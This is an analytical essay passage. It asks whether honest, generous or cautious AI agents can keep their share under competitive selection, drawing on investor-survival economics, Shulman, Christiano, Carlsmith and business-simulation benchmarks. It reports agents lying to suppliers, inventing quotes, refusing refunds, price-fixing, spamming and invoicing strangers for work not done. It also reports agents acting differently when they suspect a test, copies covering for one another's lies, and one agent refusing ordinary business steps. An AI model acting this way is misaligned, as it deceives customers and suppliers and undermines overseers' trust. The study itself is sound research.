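The larger difficulty is that a language model's dispositions are spread across billions of weights, rather than written in a line of code that sets when to cooperate, and researchers cannot yet read them reliably. A buyer can read an instruction to be honest, but whether the model will follow it in an unusual case depends on the weights. Even a buyer who could download every file might therefore be unable to tell an honest agent from one that lies only when it expects not to be caught.

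Checking that two agents are identical is much easier. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and instructions changes if anyone alters them, so it can show that an agent is the same one that thousands of customers have already dealt with. It would also expose the deployer who quietly deleted the honesty line, and it makes it harder for a new fork to use an old agent's record. The buyer would still need assurance that the agent answering questions is the one with the fingerprint, and its tools would have to match too. Even then, the fingerprint doesn't show how the agent behaves in situations that its record does not cover.

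### Loyalty among copies

Identical copies have a reason to cooperate that strangers lack. In biology, *Hamilton's rule* holds that selection favours helping a relative when

rB > C,

where C is the cost to the helper, B the benefit to the relative, and r measures how closely they are related. For full siblings r is one half, so a sacrifice of 3 has to bring a sibling more than 6. For exact copies r is 1, and a benefit of 4 is enough. A disposition to help fellow copies can therefore spread whenever the copies gain more in total than they give up. This says nothing about what each copy wants. If the instructions tell every copy to maximise its own sales, two identical copies may still fight over a customer.

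Customers are not part of the lineage, so their relatedness to the agent, r, is zero. If a lie gains the lineage 10 and loses a customer 30, the customer's loss has no weight under kin selection. Kin selection favours honesty towards customers only indirectly, when the lie would lose other copies their business.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers an extreme form of cooperation, in which copies of emulated people are willing to be deleted for their shared aims. He calls such a group a *superorganism*. It could save a worker's state at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards. It could also test a new kind of training on thousands of copies and keep only the best. Individuals who cared about their own survival would resist both. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware,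 even a modest advantage would let the superorganism outbid them for computing power. In a talk the same year, Shulman extended the argument from emulations to other intelligent programs.

Deployers already start and stop AI agents without asking them, so much of this advantage belongs to the deployer. Shulman's argument about values is more relevant here. The owners of a superorganism could test a saved copy exhaustively, in staged situations and by watching its software run, and then use only copies of it. Replacing each copy after a short time would stop its values from drifting, whether those values were good or bad. Shulman thinks such groups could staff a police force that defends a liberal constitution or one that maintains a permanent tyranny.

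A shared reputation discourages copies from lying, but it also gives a copy that is loyal to its lineage a reason to cover up another copy's lie. With 5,000 reputations at stake, the lineage loses 500,000 if one lie is discovered, and a copy that finds the lie can prevent that loss by keeping quiet. A deployer who uses one copy to audit another is relying on the agent's honesty to outweigh this incentive, and would be safer with an auditor from another lineage.

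Shulman proposes a similar solution for distrustful superorganisms. To enforce a treaty, each side would contribute copies to joint monitoring teams, which would run inside an open-source program that all sides could inspect. Every team member could independently alert the rest of the world to a violation, so copies from rival lineages would have to cooperate to cover one up.

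## Whether agents that spend on good ends can keep their share

An honest agent loses sales, a cautious one takes longer, and one that helps others uses resources it could have used to grow. Economists have studied a close parallel among investors, who differ in how much of their wealth they spend and how much they reinvest. Their results suggest what would happen to a deployer that gives away part of its agents' earnings while its rivals use theirs to run more copies.

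### The survival index

Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out which investors still have wealth in the very long run. In the markets they studied, survival depends on investors' patience and how accurately they judge the odds, but not on their taste for risk.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, a survey of this research, combine patience and accuracy in a *survival index*. For investor i it is

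s_i = log β_i − Σ ρ_s log(ρ_s / ρ_is),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world. The discount factor β_i measures patience. An investor with a β of 0.97 values consumption next year 3 percent less than consumption now. The true probability of state s is ρ_s, and ρ_is is the probability that investor i gives it. The sum is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Investors whose index is below the highest in the market vanish, which means that their consumption falls towards zero.

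Take two investors with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility, for whom a 1 percent rise in consumption is worth the same whether they are rich or poor. Such investors spend a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each year. If their discount factors are 0.97 and 0.99, the first spends 3 percent and the second 1 percent. Both earn the same return on the rest, so the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's shrinks by a factor of 0.97/0.99 each year. It halves in

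ln 2 / ln(0.99 / 0.97) ≈ 34 years.

If they start out equally rich, the first investor has a third of their combined wealth after 34 years and about 12 percent after a century.

Giving money away has the same effect as impatience. An owner who spends 1 percent of its wealth on itself and 2 percent on famine relief keeps 97 percent, even if it cares more about the future than its rival does. The result also extends to investors who follow a fixed rule without maximising anything, and these investors are more like an AI agent with written instructions. According to Blume and Easley, such an investor eventually owns everything if its rule makes its share of wealth grow fastest on average.

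Good judgement can make up for the wealth an investor loses by being generous. Suppose two investors bet once a year on an event that happens half the time. The one who spends 3 percent knows the true odds, but the thriftier one thinks the event has a 60 percent chance. That error lowers the thrifty investor's index by 0.0204, which almost exactly cancels its advantage in patience. If it believed the chance was 61 percent, the investor who spends 3 percent would win. An agent that deceives itself to sell more, as Hendrycks fears, would be at a similar disadvantage if it also invested based on its false beliefs.

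An agent can survive without keeping a steady share. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, a lecture on the same theory, considers equally patient investors whose beliefs differ but are equally far from the truth. Their shares keep swinging between nearly nothing and nearly everything.

### Where the result fails

These conclusions depend on strong assumptions. Investors must live forever, discount the future at a constant rate and add up their satisfaction period by period. Markets must be *complete*, meaning investors can buy a claim that pays out in any particular state of the world. The total supply of goods must stay below a fixed ceiling.

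Taste for risk drops out of the index only because of that ceiling. If the economy grows at a rate g, Blume and Easley add a term δg to the index for a common family of utility functions, where δ is zero for logarithmic utility and negative for investors who get less out of extra consumption as they grow richer. With 3 percent growth, an investor with a β of 0.99 and a δ of −1 has an index of about −0.040, lower than the −0.030 of a logarithmic investor with a β of 0.97. The first investor expects to be rich later and would gain little from being richer still, so they spend more now. How much investors save therefore matters more than how patient they are.

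Incomplete markets can even reward bad judgement. If overly optimistic investors bid up an asset's price, well-informed investors may reasonably decide to save less and consume more. The most compelling example in Blume and Easley (2006), *The Market Organism*, is an optimist who saves too much and comes to dominate the market as a result. This is discouraging for cautious agents, since the optimist wins by overestimating what its investments will earn. Borovička (2013), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, drops the assumption that investors add up satisfaction period by period. Investors with less accurate beliefs can then survive alongside better-informed ones, or dominate them.

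Firms that pay out their profits face a related problem, because dividends take money out of the firm just as charitable spending does. Blume and Easley's survey describes a model by Dutta and Radner (1999) in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while firms that follow some other rules have a chance of lasting forever.

### How fast generous owners lose ground

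Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied investors who were wrong about how fast the economy would grow. If everyone had the same preferences, those investors eventually lost their share of the market, but the process was "excessively slow" with realistic numbers. Even slight differences in preferences could let an investor with badly mistaken beliefs dominate the market.

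The betting example shows why selection on beliefs can take so long. An investor who thinks an event has a 52 percent chance, when the true chance is 50 percent, takes about 870 years to lose half its relative wealth. Small gifts also reduce relative wealth slowly. An owner who gives away an extra 0.1 percent of its wealth each year loses half its relative wealth in about 690 years.

Generous owners may give away a share of their income rather than a share of their wealth. Suppose one owner gives away half its investment earnings and a rival reinvests all of them. With a return of 5 percent a year, the generous owner's wealth relative to the rival's halves in about 29 years. If AI agents could double their owners' capital every year, it would halve in less than two and a half years. Giving away a fixed percentage of wealth each year has an effect on relative wealth that doesn't depend on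 the rate of return.

### Growing first and giving later

An altruist can avoid this loss by waiting. In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argued that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. Both do better by gathering resources first, so the altruist has no reason to start making people happy while the other takes over. He expects that, if selection works efficiently, the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who today care about what happens then.

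Suppose two altruists each start with 1 million and earn 5 percent a year. Both spend 1 percent of their wealth on themselves each year. The first also gives away 2 percent a year, while the second gives nothing for a century. After that century, the first has given away about 5.7 million and has 6.3 million left. The second has about 48 million to give, and has kept pace with any selfish rival that saved as much.

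History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. The first is that animals and people mostly pursue immediate goals, so selection has favoured those who want to multiply or acquire things for their own sake. The second is that people can't reliably pass on their values. Children differ from their parents, and a foundation has to hire staff, who gradually bring its values back towards everyone else's. Machine intelligence could remove the second obstacle by letting each generation choose the values of the next.

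Shulman made a similar argument in 2012 about civilisations that spread through space. A probe already has to carry a huge store of technical knowledge, so an instruction to create happy lives at the end of the journey would add almost nothing to its load. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be only a hundredth of a light year behind a rival without it after ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe also limits how far any probe can travel, so such a small handicap would not have time to become decisive.

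Waiting to spend can fail in several ways. Some good ends can't wait, since people who need famine relief this year won't benefit from a larger fund next century. The fund also has to survive theft, taxation and war. And the altruist eventually has to start spending, after which its share falls if its rivals keep growing. That is acceptable if the altruist has bought what it wanted, but dangerous if the rivals can use their larger share to seize what is left.

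The intention to give may also disappear while the altruist waits. Until the money is due, an agent that will give it away behaves the same as one that never will, so selection neither removes nor protects the intention. If half a percent of such agents lose it each year through careless retraining or edited instructions, only about 61 percent will still have it after a century. Exact copying would prevent this, but a lineage that never changed would probably fall behind technically.

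A reader of Christiano's post suggested that agents with stable values and long-term plans may be too inefficient to survive among rivals with other designs. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future seemed weak in the long run, and could win only through something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. He agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He thought people would probably handle this, but put the probability below 90 percent.

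For today's AI agents, the deployer's patience matters more than the agent's. An agent that earns money for a firm usually can't save it for a good cause, and an owner who judges agents by monthly revenue may replace the agent long before any plan matures.

### Copying whatever works

Patience is one case of a broader idea, the *strategy-stealing assumption*. If agents with bad values find an effective way to gain power, agents with good values can use it too, then use that power for better ends. Good agents that start with a tenth of all resources should therefore be able to keep about a tenth.

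The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could steal it and have an extra move as well. According to a comment on *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Christiano brought the term into discussions of advanced AI in 2019.

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrated the assumption with a utilitarian competing against an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally build. The assumption is plausible here because both care about the result and neither objects to any particular way of getting there.

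### Carlsmith on whether goodness can compete

Carlsmith separates this problem from several others. He thinks advanced AI will outcompete human workers in almost every job, but that human values might still direct the AI's work, much as parents' values direct the guard they hire to protect their children. It may also be harder to train an AI to pursue good ends than to pursue something easily measured, such as clicks. He sets this difficulty aside too, because solving it would not remove any disadvantage that comes from the good values themselves.

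Carlsmith treats competition that leaves everyone worse off as a separate case. In an arms race, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else, so they share an interest in an agreement, even if it is hard to reach. He is fairly optimistic about such cases because better technology may make commitments easier to keep.

His hardest case is what he calls *locusts*, agents that value only growing and consuming resources. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. The utilitarian and the paperclip-maker both want to use the galaxy, so they could agree to stop burning it. The locust has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn the galaxy. If burning galaxies does give it an advantage, its rivals must either waste the resources they hoped to use or fall behind.

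Carlsmith's worry resembles Bostrom's fear that efficient but joyless agents would crowd out the rest, but Carlsmith doesn't assume that a locust world would be worthless. Locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and perhaps any sufficiently intelligent agent is conscious. He is less hopeful that such a world would contain pleasure, beauty and kindness to the weak.

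Carlsmith lists other ways in which good values might put an agent at a disadvantage:

- It may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when its rivals do not.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny.
- It may have to protect vulnerable humans whom its rivals can ignore.
- It may spend resources on keeping its values stable, while its rivals don't care what their successors want.
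- Its values may be harder to persuade others to adopt.
- It may stop to reflect while a reckless rival goes ahead, even if that rival is making a mistake by its own standards.

All but the first and last of these could also affect an agent whose only aim is to do as much good as possible. Such an agent might accept some suffering or tyranny in order to win, but it would have to weigh that harm against whatever good it achieved afterwards.

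Carlsmith admits that his argument is slightly unfair to goodness because he gets to choose its opponent. There are so many possible value systems that some will almost certainly have an advantage over any given one. Actual competition might never produce a pure locust. But when an audience member suggested that half-locusts were more realistic, he answered that the pressure would still be in the same direction. An agent that starts to value growth for its own sake may gain a slight advantage over one that values it only as a means.

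Another questioner suggested that markets reward goodness, since sellers have to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the money behind them. A market of unconscious agents buying staples and paperclips could work well and contain nothing most people value.

He concludes that the best futures probably require a lot of restraint on competition, at least where locusts are concerned. This prospect also frightens him, because the power to prevent dangerous values from spreading could produce tyranny or stagnation.

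### Replies to the talk

In the most detailed reply, a commenter disputes how much locusts could destroy. The commenter thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that conflict in space favours defenders, so leaving locusts alone might lose only around 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. Distances are so great that whoever reaches a star first could hold it with a small fraction of its resources, while an attacker would have to send far more. Carlsmith had said in the talk that he was surprised by how confident people are about this.

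The same commenter gives reasons for doubt. The most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets. Someone might also be able to trigger *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. The commenter puts the chance that this is possible at perhaps 40 percent, and treats it as a separate danger because nobody would gain resources from it.

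A strong defence also protects only what an agent already holds. Locusts could still win the race for unclaimed resources, and another comment warns that a rush to launch probes would disadvantage anyone who wanted to think first. The 20 percent figure therefore seems too low if much of the universe is still unclaimed when the race begins. Similarly, property law and loyal customers can protect an established firm but don't help it win a new market.

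Other commenters question how bad competition or its alternative would be. One is more sympathetic to locusts than most, and doubts that humanity must freeze its present values to prevent disaster. Another thinks people could design a stable government acceptable to many value systems, given better technology and more time than they have had so far.

Another comment distinguishes two kinds of values. Some are strategies by which an animal, a person or a culture survives. Others are goals, such as making paperclips or maximising happiness, that need not affect how an agent survives. Strategy-stealing is much more plausible for goals, because an agent can change its strategy and keep its goal. An agent whose value is itself a way of acting cannot change its strategy without giving up that value.

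### Why patience helps generosity more than honesty

Honesty is a value of this kind. Suppose a charity owns the filter shop. Using the earlier figures, it would make a profit of 50 per 100 conversations with the honest agent and 70 with the dishonest one. If the charity cares only about what it can give away, it can run the dishonest agent, as its rivals do, and donate the extra 20. If it also cares about honesty, it can't copy them, because that would mean lying.

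An agent can delay giving for a century and still be generous, but it can't postpone honesty, because the customers it lies to in the meantime are still deceived. Patience can even increase the temptation to lie. If nobody will ever discover a lie, an altruist who expects to invest the proceeds for many years has more to gain from it than one who would spend them tomorrow.

Patience helps deter a seller from lying when customers might discover the lie. A seller with a discount factor of 0.97 values a steady future profit at about 32 times one year's earnings, while a seller with a discount factor of 0.99 values it at 99 times. About a third of the risk of discovery is therefore enough to deter the more patient seller. Selection for patience could strengthen the reputational reasons for honesty, but it adds nothing when a lie doesn't put the seller's reputation at risk.

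Much the same applies to caution. A patient owner has good reason to avoid a gamble that could destroy its own capital, since it would lose many years of growth, but this reason does not extend to risks that fall entirely on other people. An agent also cannot always make up for time it spends checking, because a reckless rival may take a market or resource in the meantime and never have to give it back.

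An honest owner can still offset the cost of honesty by spending less. Suppose honesty reduces its annual return from 5 percent to 4 percent. If it spends 1 percent of its wealth each year, it grows as fast as a dishonest rival that spends just under 2 percent. But it grows more slowly than an equally thrifty dishonest rival, and selection for patience will tend to make such rivals more common.

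## What AI agents do when they compete to make money

According to premise 3 of the argument against honesty, honest agents gain copies more slowly than otherwise identical agents that lie. If owners copy the agents that earn the most, the premise depends on whether lying raises earnings. Much of the evidence on this question comes from the company Andon Labs, which has language models run small businesses, most of them simulated.

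### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds wholesalers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend partly on price, season, weather and day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

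Andon designed the suppliers to be difficult. Some quote unreasonable prices or try to change a deal after making it, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can arrive late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. Under the agent's instructions, only its final bank balance counts.

In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other and trade, but Andon scores each one separately. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports that in a July 2026 round the agents knew their rivals were AIs but saw only human pseudonyms, so they could not tell which models they faced.

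### Earnings and conduct

The balances below are averages from runs in which each agent worked alone. The conduct described comes from both solo runs and Arena games. Most of the figures are from the benchmark's leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The Fable 5.2 figure is from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI the GPT models and xAI the Grok models.

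| Model | Solo balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for; did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier quotes, paid almost no refunds, proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented supplier quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds; did not collude |
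| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | Suspected a test and ordered too little at a time |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No lies to suppliers found; paid refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds; rejected collusion about thirty times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and refunded every customer; joined some price cartels |

Misconduct and earnings are not closely related here. The five models that lied to suppliers averaged about $11,260. The three GPT models that Andon did not catch lying to suppliers averaged about $10,890, and they include both the highest and lowest earners in the table. But the models differ in ability, so we can't tell from these averages how lying affected earnings. Astra might have earned even more by lying, and Opus 5.5 might have earned less if it had told the truth.

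Opus 4.7 earned about $3,400 more than GPT-5.5 when each worked alone, but GPT-5.5 earned more in the Arena, where models compete directly. In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. GPT-6 Sol won in September, averaging $10,530 against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. It lied to suppliers, but both of its rivals also lied.

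A deployer would also consider what each agent costs to run. A simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, and Sol earns 93 percent as much as Astra. A deployer with a fixed computing budget and plenty of vending machines could run nearly eight copies of Sol for the price of one Astra. Sol would then spread because it is cheap, and its habit of lying to suppliers would spread with it, even if the lies earned nothing.

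### What a lie to a supplier is worth

Andon treats asking for a low price as ordinary bargaining. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule excludes honest mistakes, but it could also miss lies that don't show up in the model's reasoning.

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for but failed to get. The rival matched the invented price, which lowered the agent's cost per soda by about a quarter. In another run, it lowered the prices it had really paid by about 21 percent and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. Claude World, an unofficial site about Anthropic's models, describes an older case in which Opus 4.6 falsely claimed to buy exclusively from one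 supplier and got a 40 percent discount.

These lies seem to have worked, but an honest buyer could also have asked for $1.00. Nobody observed what price an honest request would have got, so we don't know how much the lies saved. According to Andon, the models that earn most tend to find cheap goods by negotiating persistently or looking for better suppliers, neither of which requires lying.

A supplier in these simulations may also never discover the lie. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates a market in which agents depend more on each other. Six agents run two farms, two coffee roasters and two retailers, and trade with one another for 90 simulated days, each trying to maximise its own income. Researchers could use a market like this to check whether an agent that lies loses its trading partners.

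Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices sometimes but showed none of its predecessors' deception, and that it earned much less than Opus 4.7. At first sight, this result suggests that honesty reduces earnings. Opus 4.8 accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and Opus 4.7's lies may explain part of that gap.

But Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership", and often left its machine mostly empty. Refusing to lie explains neither mistake. The model did much better when Andon lowered its reasoning setting, which did not change its values as far as anyone knows. Andon suspects that long reasoning had filled the model's working memory, so it had to summarise its records more often and lost more information.

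Andon's co-founder Petersson (2026) offers a further explanation in the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, saying that Anthropic had removed a part of the model's training meant to develop business skills. If that part also taught the model to bargain ruthlessly, removing it would have reduced both earnings and lying, even if the lies had never made money.

### What refunds cost

Refunds allow a better estimate because the payments are on record. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refunded customers $655 over six Arena games, while Opus 5 refunded $8.54. GPT-5.6 Sol still won, and its refunds averaged about $109 a game, or 1.5 percent of its final balance.

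Suppose a fork of GPT-5.6 Sol refused every refund but otherwise behaved identically. It would finish each year about 1.5 percent richer than the original. If an owner reassigned copies once a year in proportion to year-end balances, the agents that pay refunds would take about 300 years to fall from 90 to 10 percent of the population. If the owner reassigned copies every week on the same basis, the same decline would take about six years.

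Even 1.5 percent may be too high for a real shop. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. The simulated machine has a steady supply of passers-by, but a cheated customer in a real office building might stop using the machine and warn colleagues.

### Price-fixing

A price cartel helps all its members at their customers' expense, whereas lying to a supplier helps only the agent that lies, at the supplier's expense. An agent in the Arena can therefore earn more by colluding without gaining on its rivals. If a cartel raises two agents' earnings by 20 percent each, an owner who compares them will still copy them in the same proportions as before. But collusion could help vending agents multiply faster than agents in other businesses.

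Cartels also cannot explain the solo balances in the table, including Opus 5's $11,182, since an agent working alone has no rivals to collude with. In the Arena, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. It also broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Breaking a truce takes customers from rivals, but Opus 5 still finished second.

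Claude Fable 5 did worse in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena games, and it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 had joined cartels in earlier games but accepted no invitations to join one in these five. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude.

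Some agents decline to collude for reasons that might not last. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, refused to collude on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gain. Opus 4.8 was more likely to mention the risk of punishment. When it decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, it joined a cartel and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. The two models would probably behave differently in a market without enforcement.

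### Caution and suspicion

Claude Fable 5.2, which Andon tested in November 2026, recognised Vending-Bench and remembered details from the paper that introduced it. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it thought customer complaints were test questions. It was partly right, since Andon does program suppliers to cheat and fail.

Fable 5.2's suspicion cost it money. It placed small orders that did not qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40 percent more for the same goods. It came twelfth, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Andon thinks reluctance to take risks explains only part of the poor result, and the model also had trouble keeping track of its business. Fable 5.2 still earned far more than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which averaged $5,422.

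Opus 4.8 lost money because it trusted suppliers too much, and Fable 5.2 because it trusted them too little. Selection on earnings in such a market would favour moderate caution, since both models were risking their own money. The payoff is different when caution protects other people. GPT-6 Sol promised to pull some stock but sold it anyway. It kept the revenue, and any harm would have fallen on the customers.

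### One model, with and without honesty

Comparing different models cannot separate honesty from skill, but an experiment on a single model could. Researchers would run two versions of GPT-6 Sol, for example. One version's instructions would forbid it to tell suppliers anything false, and the other's would instead include a line of about the same length on an unimportant subject. Both versions would face the same weather and supplier failures, and the researchers would check the emails to see whether the first version lied less.

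An instruction like this can change how agents behave. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of how AI managers treat the AI agents under them, in which a clear instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. But an agent told not to lie might also become too timid to ask for discounts at all, and the experiment would then overstate how much money honesty costs.

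Suppose final balances vary from run to run with a standard deviation of $2,000, and honesty costs GPT-6 Sol 5 percent of its earnings, or about $720. The experiment would then need about 120 runs of each version, for a total of about $25,000 in fees, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With six runs per version, the number Andon gave each of its new models, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of more than $3,000.

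Each disposition would need its own test, because a rule against lying, a rule against collusion and a rule requiring refunds could all have different costs. The two versions should also compete in the Arena, where an honest agent might lose customers to a twin with cheaper supplies. None of this involves any copying. (Other experiments have kept the winning agents and revised or retrained them.)

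### Fifteen real businesses

In late 2026 Andon Labs also let models start businesses with real money and real customers, in its *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench). Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the agents had bank accounts, web hosting and email, but no human help running the businesses. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

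All 15 businesses lost money, even before the cost of computing. Spending in this table is revenue plus losses.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Average spending per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $342 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $282 |

Astra came first by doing the least. It would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, asked for human help 21 times, and read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. It had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) attributes that conclusion more to pessimism than to data. All 15 businesses lost money, so each would have done better by never opening. Fable recovered 41 cents of every dollar it spent, and Neon recovered 9 cents.

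Caution had an advantage over 77 hours that it might not keep over a longer period, because the agents had to pay for advertising at once, while any repeat customers would have come later. Fable's worst business, which printed funeral programmes, lost $503 despite making two sales worth $338. After a year it might have had regular orders from funeral homes, or it might have lost thousands. An owner who reviews agents every month may therefore overvalue caution when the costs of acting come before the benefits, though the same owner may undervalue caution that guards against rare disasters.

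In MMM-Bench, Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have, while Fable refused to give a false birth date. Neon lost more money than Fable, but with five businesses each and such different spending, the false dates probably contributed little to the difference.

### Agents whose businesses are failing

Reputation restrains an agent less when its business is about to close. The paper known as "Claude Coke", from the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, is about agents whose businesses are failing. If agents lie more when they are losing money, comparing earnings with conduct will make lying look less profitable than it is, because liars will have low average earnings even if each lie brings in a little extra.

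In one real-money experiment, an agent turned to worse conduct after a setback. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its service providers blocked its emails. It then invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them until one recipient complained in public.

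None of the seven earned anything. Bottleneck cancelled the invoices immediately, so the experiment does not show whether anyone would have paid. But the blocked emails and the public complaint both came within three days, and responses like these from outsiders can make misconduct unprofitable.

A model's good conduct in one setting may not carry over to another. Andon had not caught GPT-5.6 Sol lying to suppliers in its simulations. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the same model took over a real phone app for 24 hours, with instructions to grow the business as much as possible. It lied, sent spam, gained five users and made no sales.

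### Instructions to do whatever it takes

Agents in Vending-Bench are instructed to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance, and some critics think this makes the misconduct hard to interpret. An honest person can bluff in the board game Diplomacy, and perhaps an honest model can do the same in a business game. Others reply that Diplomacy players have all agreed to a game of deception, whereas nobody told the agents that lying was part of Vending-Bench. They also think many people would refuse to lie in Vending-Bench even if they knew it was fake.

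The instructions do not require a model to lie, since GPT-6 Astra came close to the top of the leaderboard without doing so. Petersson notes that Andon never asks the agents to collude or deceive. Misconduct is simply profitable in the simulation for agents that get away with it, as tax fraud is in real life.

The objection matters less to the argument about selection than it first appears, because a deployer under competitive pressure may well tell its agent to maximise profit without mentioning honesty. Vending-Bench shows how some models behave under such instructions, but it doesn't show that they would lie if a deployer told them not to.

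### Agents that recognise a test

Many of the agents suspected that their customers were not real. Fable 5 considered withholding a refund because the customer was only part of the simulation. Petersson accepts this as a serious limitation, and notes that Anthropic has also found its models behave differently when they recognise a simulation. An agent that cheats simulated customers might treat real ones fairly, but the Bottleneck experiments, in which real people received the false invoices, suggest that this is not always so.

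If an agent recognizes that it is in a simulation, that affects what we can learn from the test about its values more than what we can learn about profit. If a supplier lowers its price in response to a false quote, the lie raises the agent's profit whether or not the agent believes the supplier exists. The evidence about profit depends more on how realistic the suppliers and customers are, and Petersson says that a simulation can't reproduce real customers perfectly. Real wholesalers might ask to see the rival's quote, or might already know what their competitors charge.

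Andon's proposed solution is to clone a real business at a chosen moment. The agent keeps its memory of dealing with real people, but everything after that moment is simulated. Petersson reports that agents are then much less likely to suspect a test, especially in the first few exchanges.

Andon used the method to replay a request for a song closely associated with Nazi marches, which Gemini had received while running a real radio station. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. Researchers could clone a shop in the same way and run one model in it with and without an honesty rule. They would still have to decide how the simulated customers respond to a lie, and the measured cost of honesty would depend heavily on that choice.

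## What happens when winning behaviour is kept and passed on

Success in Vending-Bench has no effect on later runs, which start with the same weights, instructions and $500. Other experiments let success affect what happens next. Some make more copies of winning agents, which is selection. Others produce adaptation by retraining a model on its winning messages, letting an agent rewrite its own instructions after a contest, or letting agents see what worked for their colleagues.

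### Training on messages that won

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source text. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, who each read two messages and chose one.

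El and Zou compared two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model writes two pitches for the same product and the audience votes between them. The model is then trained to make the winning pitch and the reasoning that led to it more likely, and the losing pitch is discarded. *Text feedback* does the same but also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two pitches.

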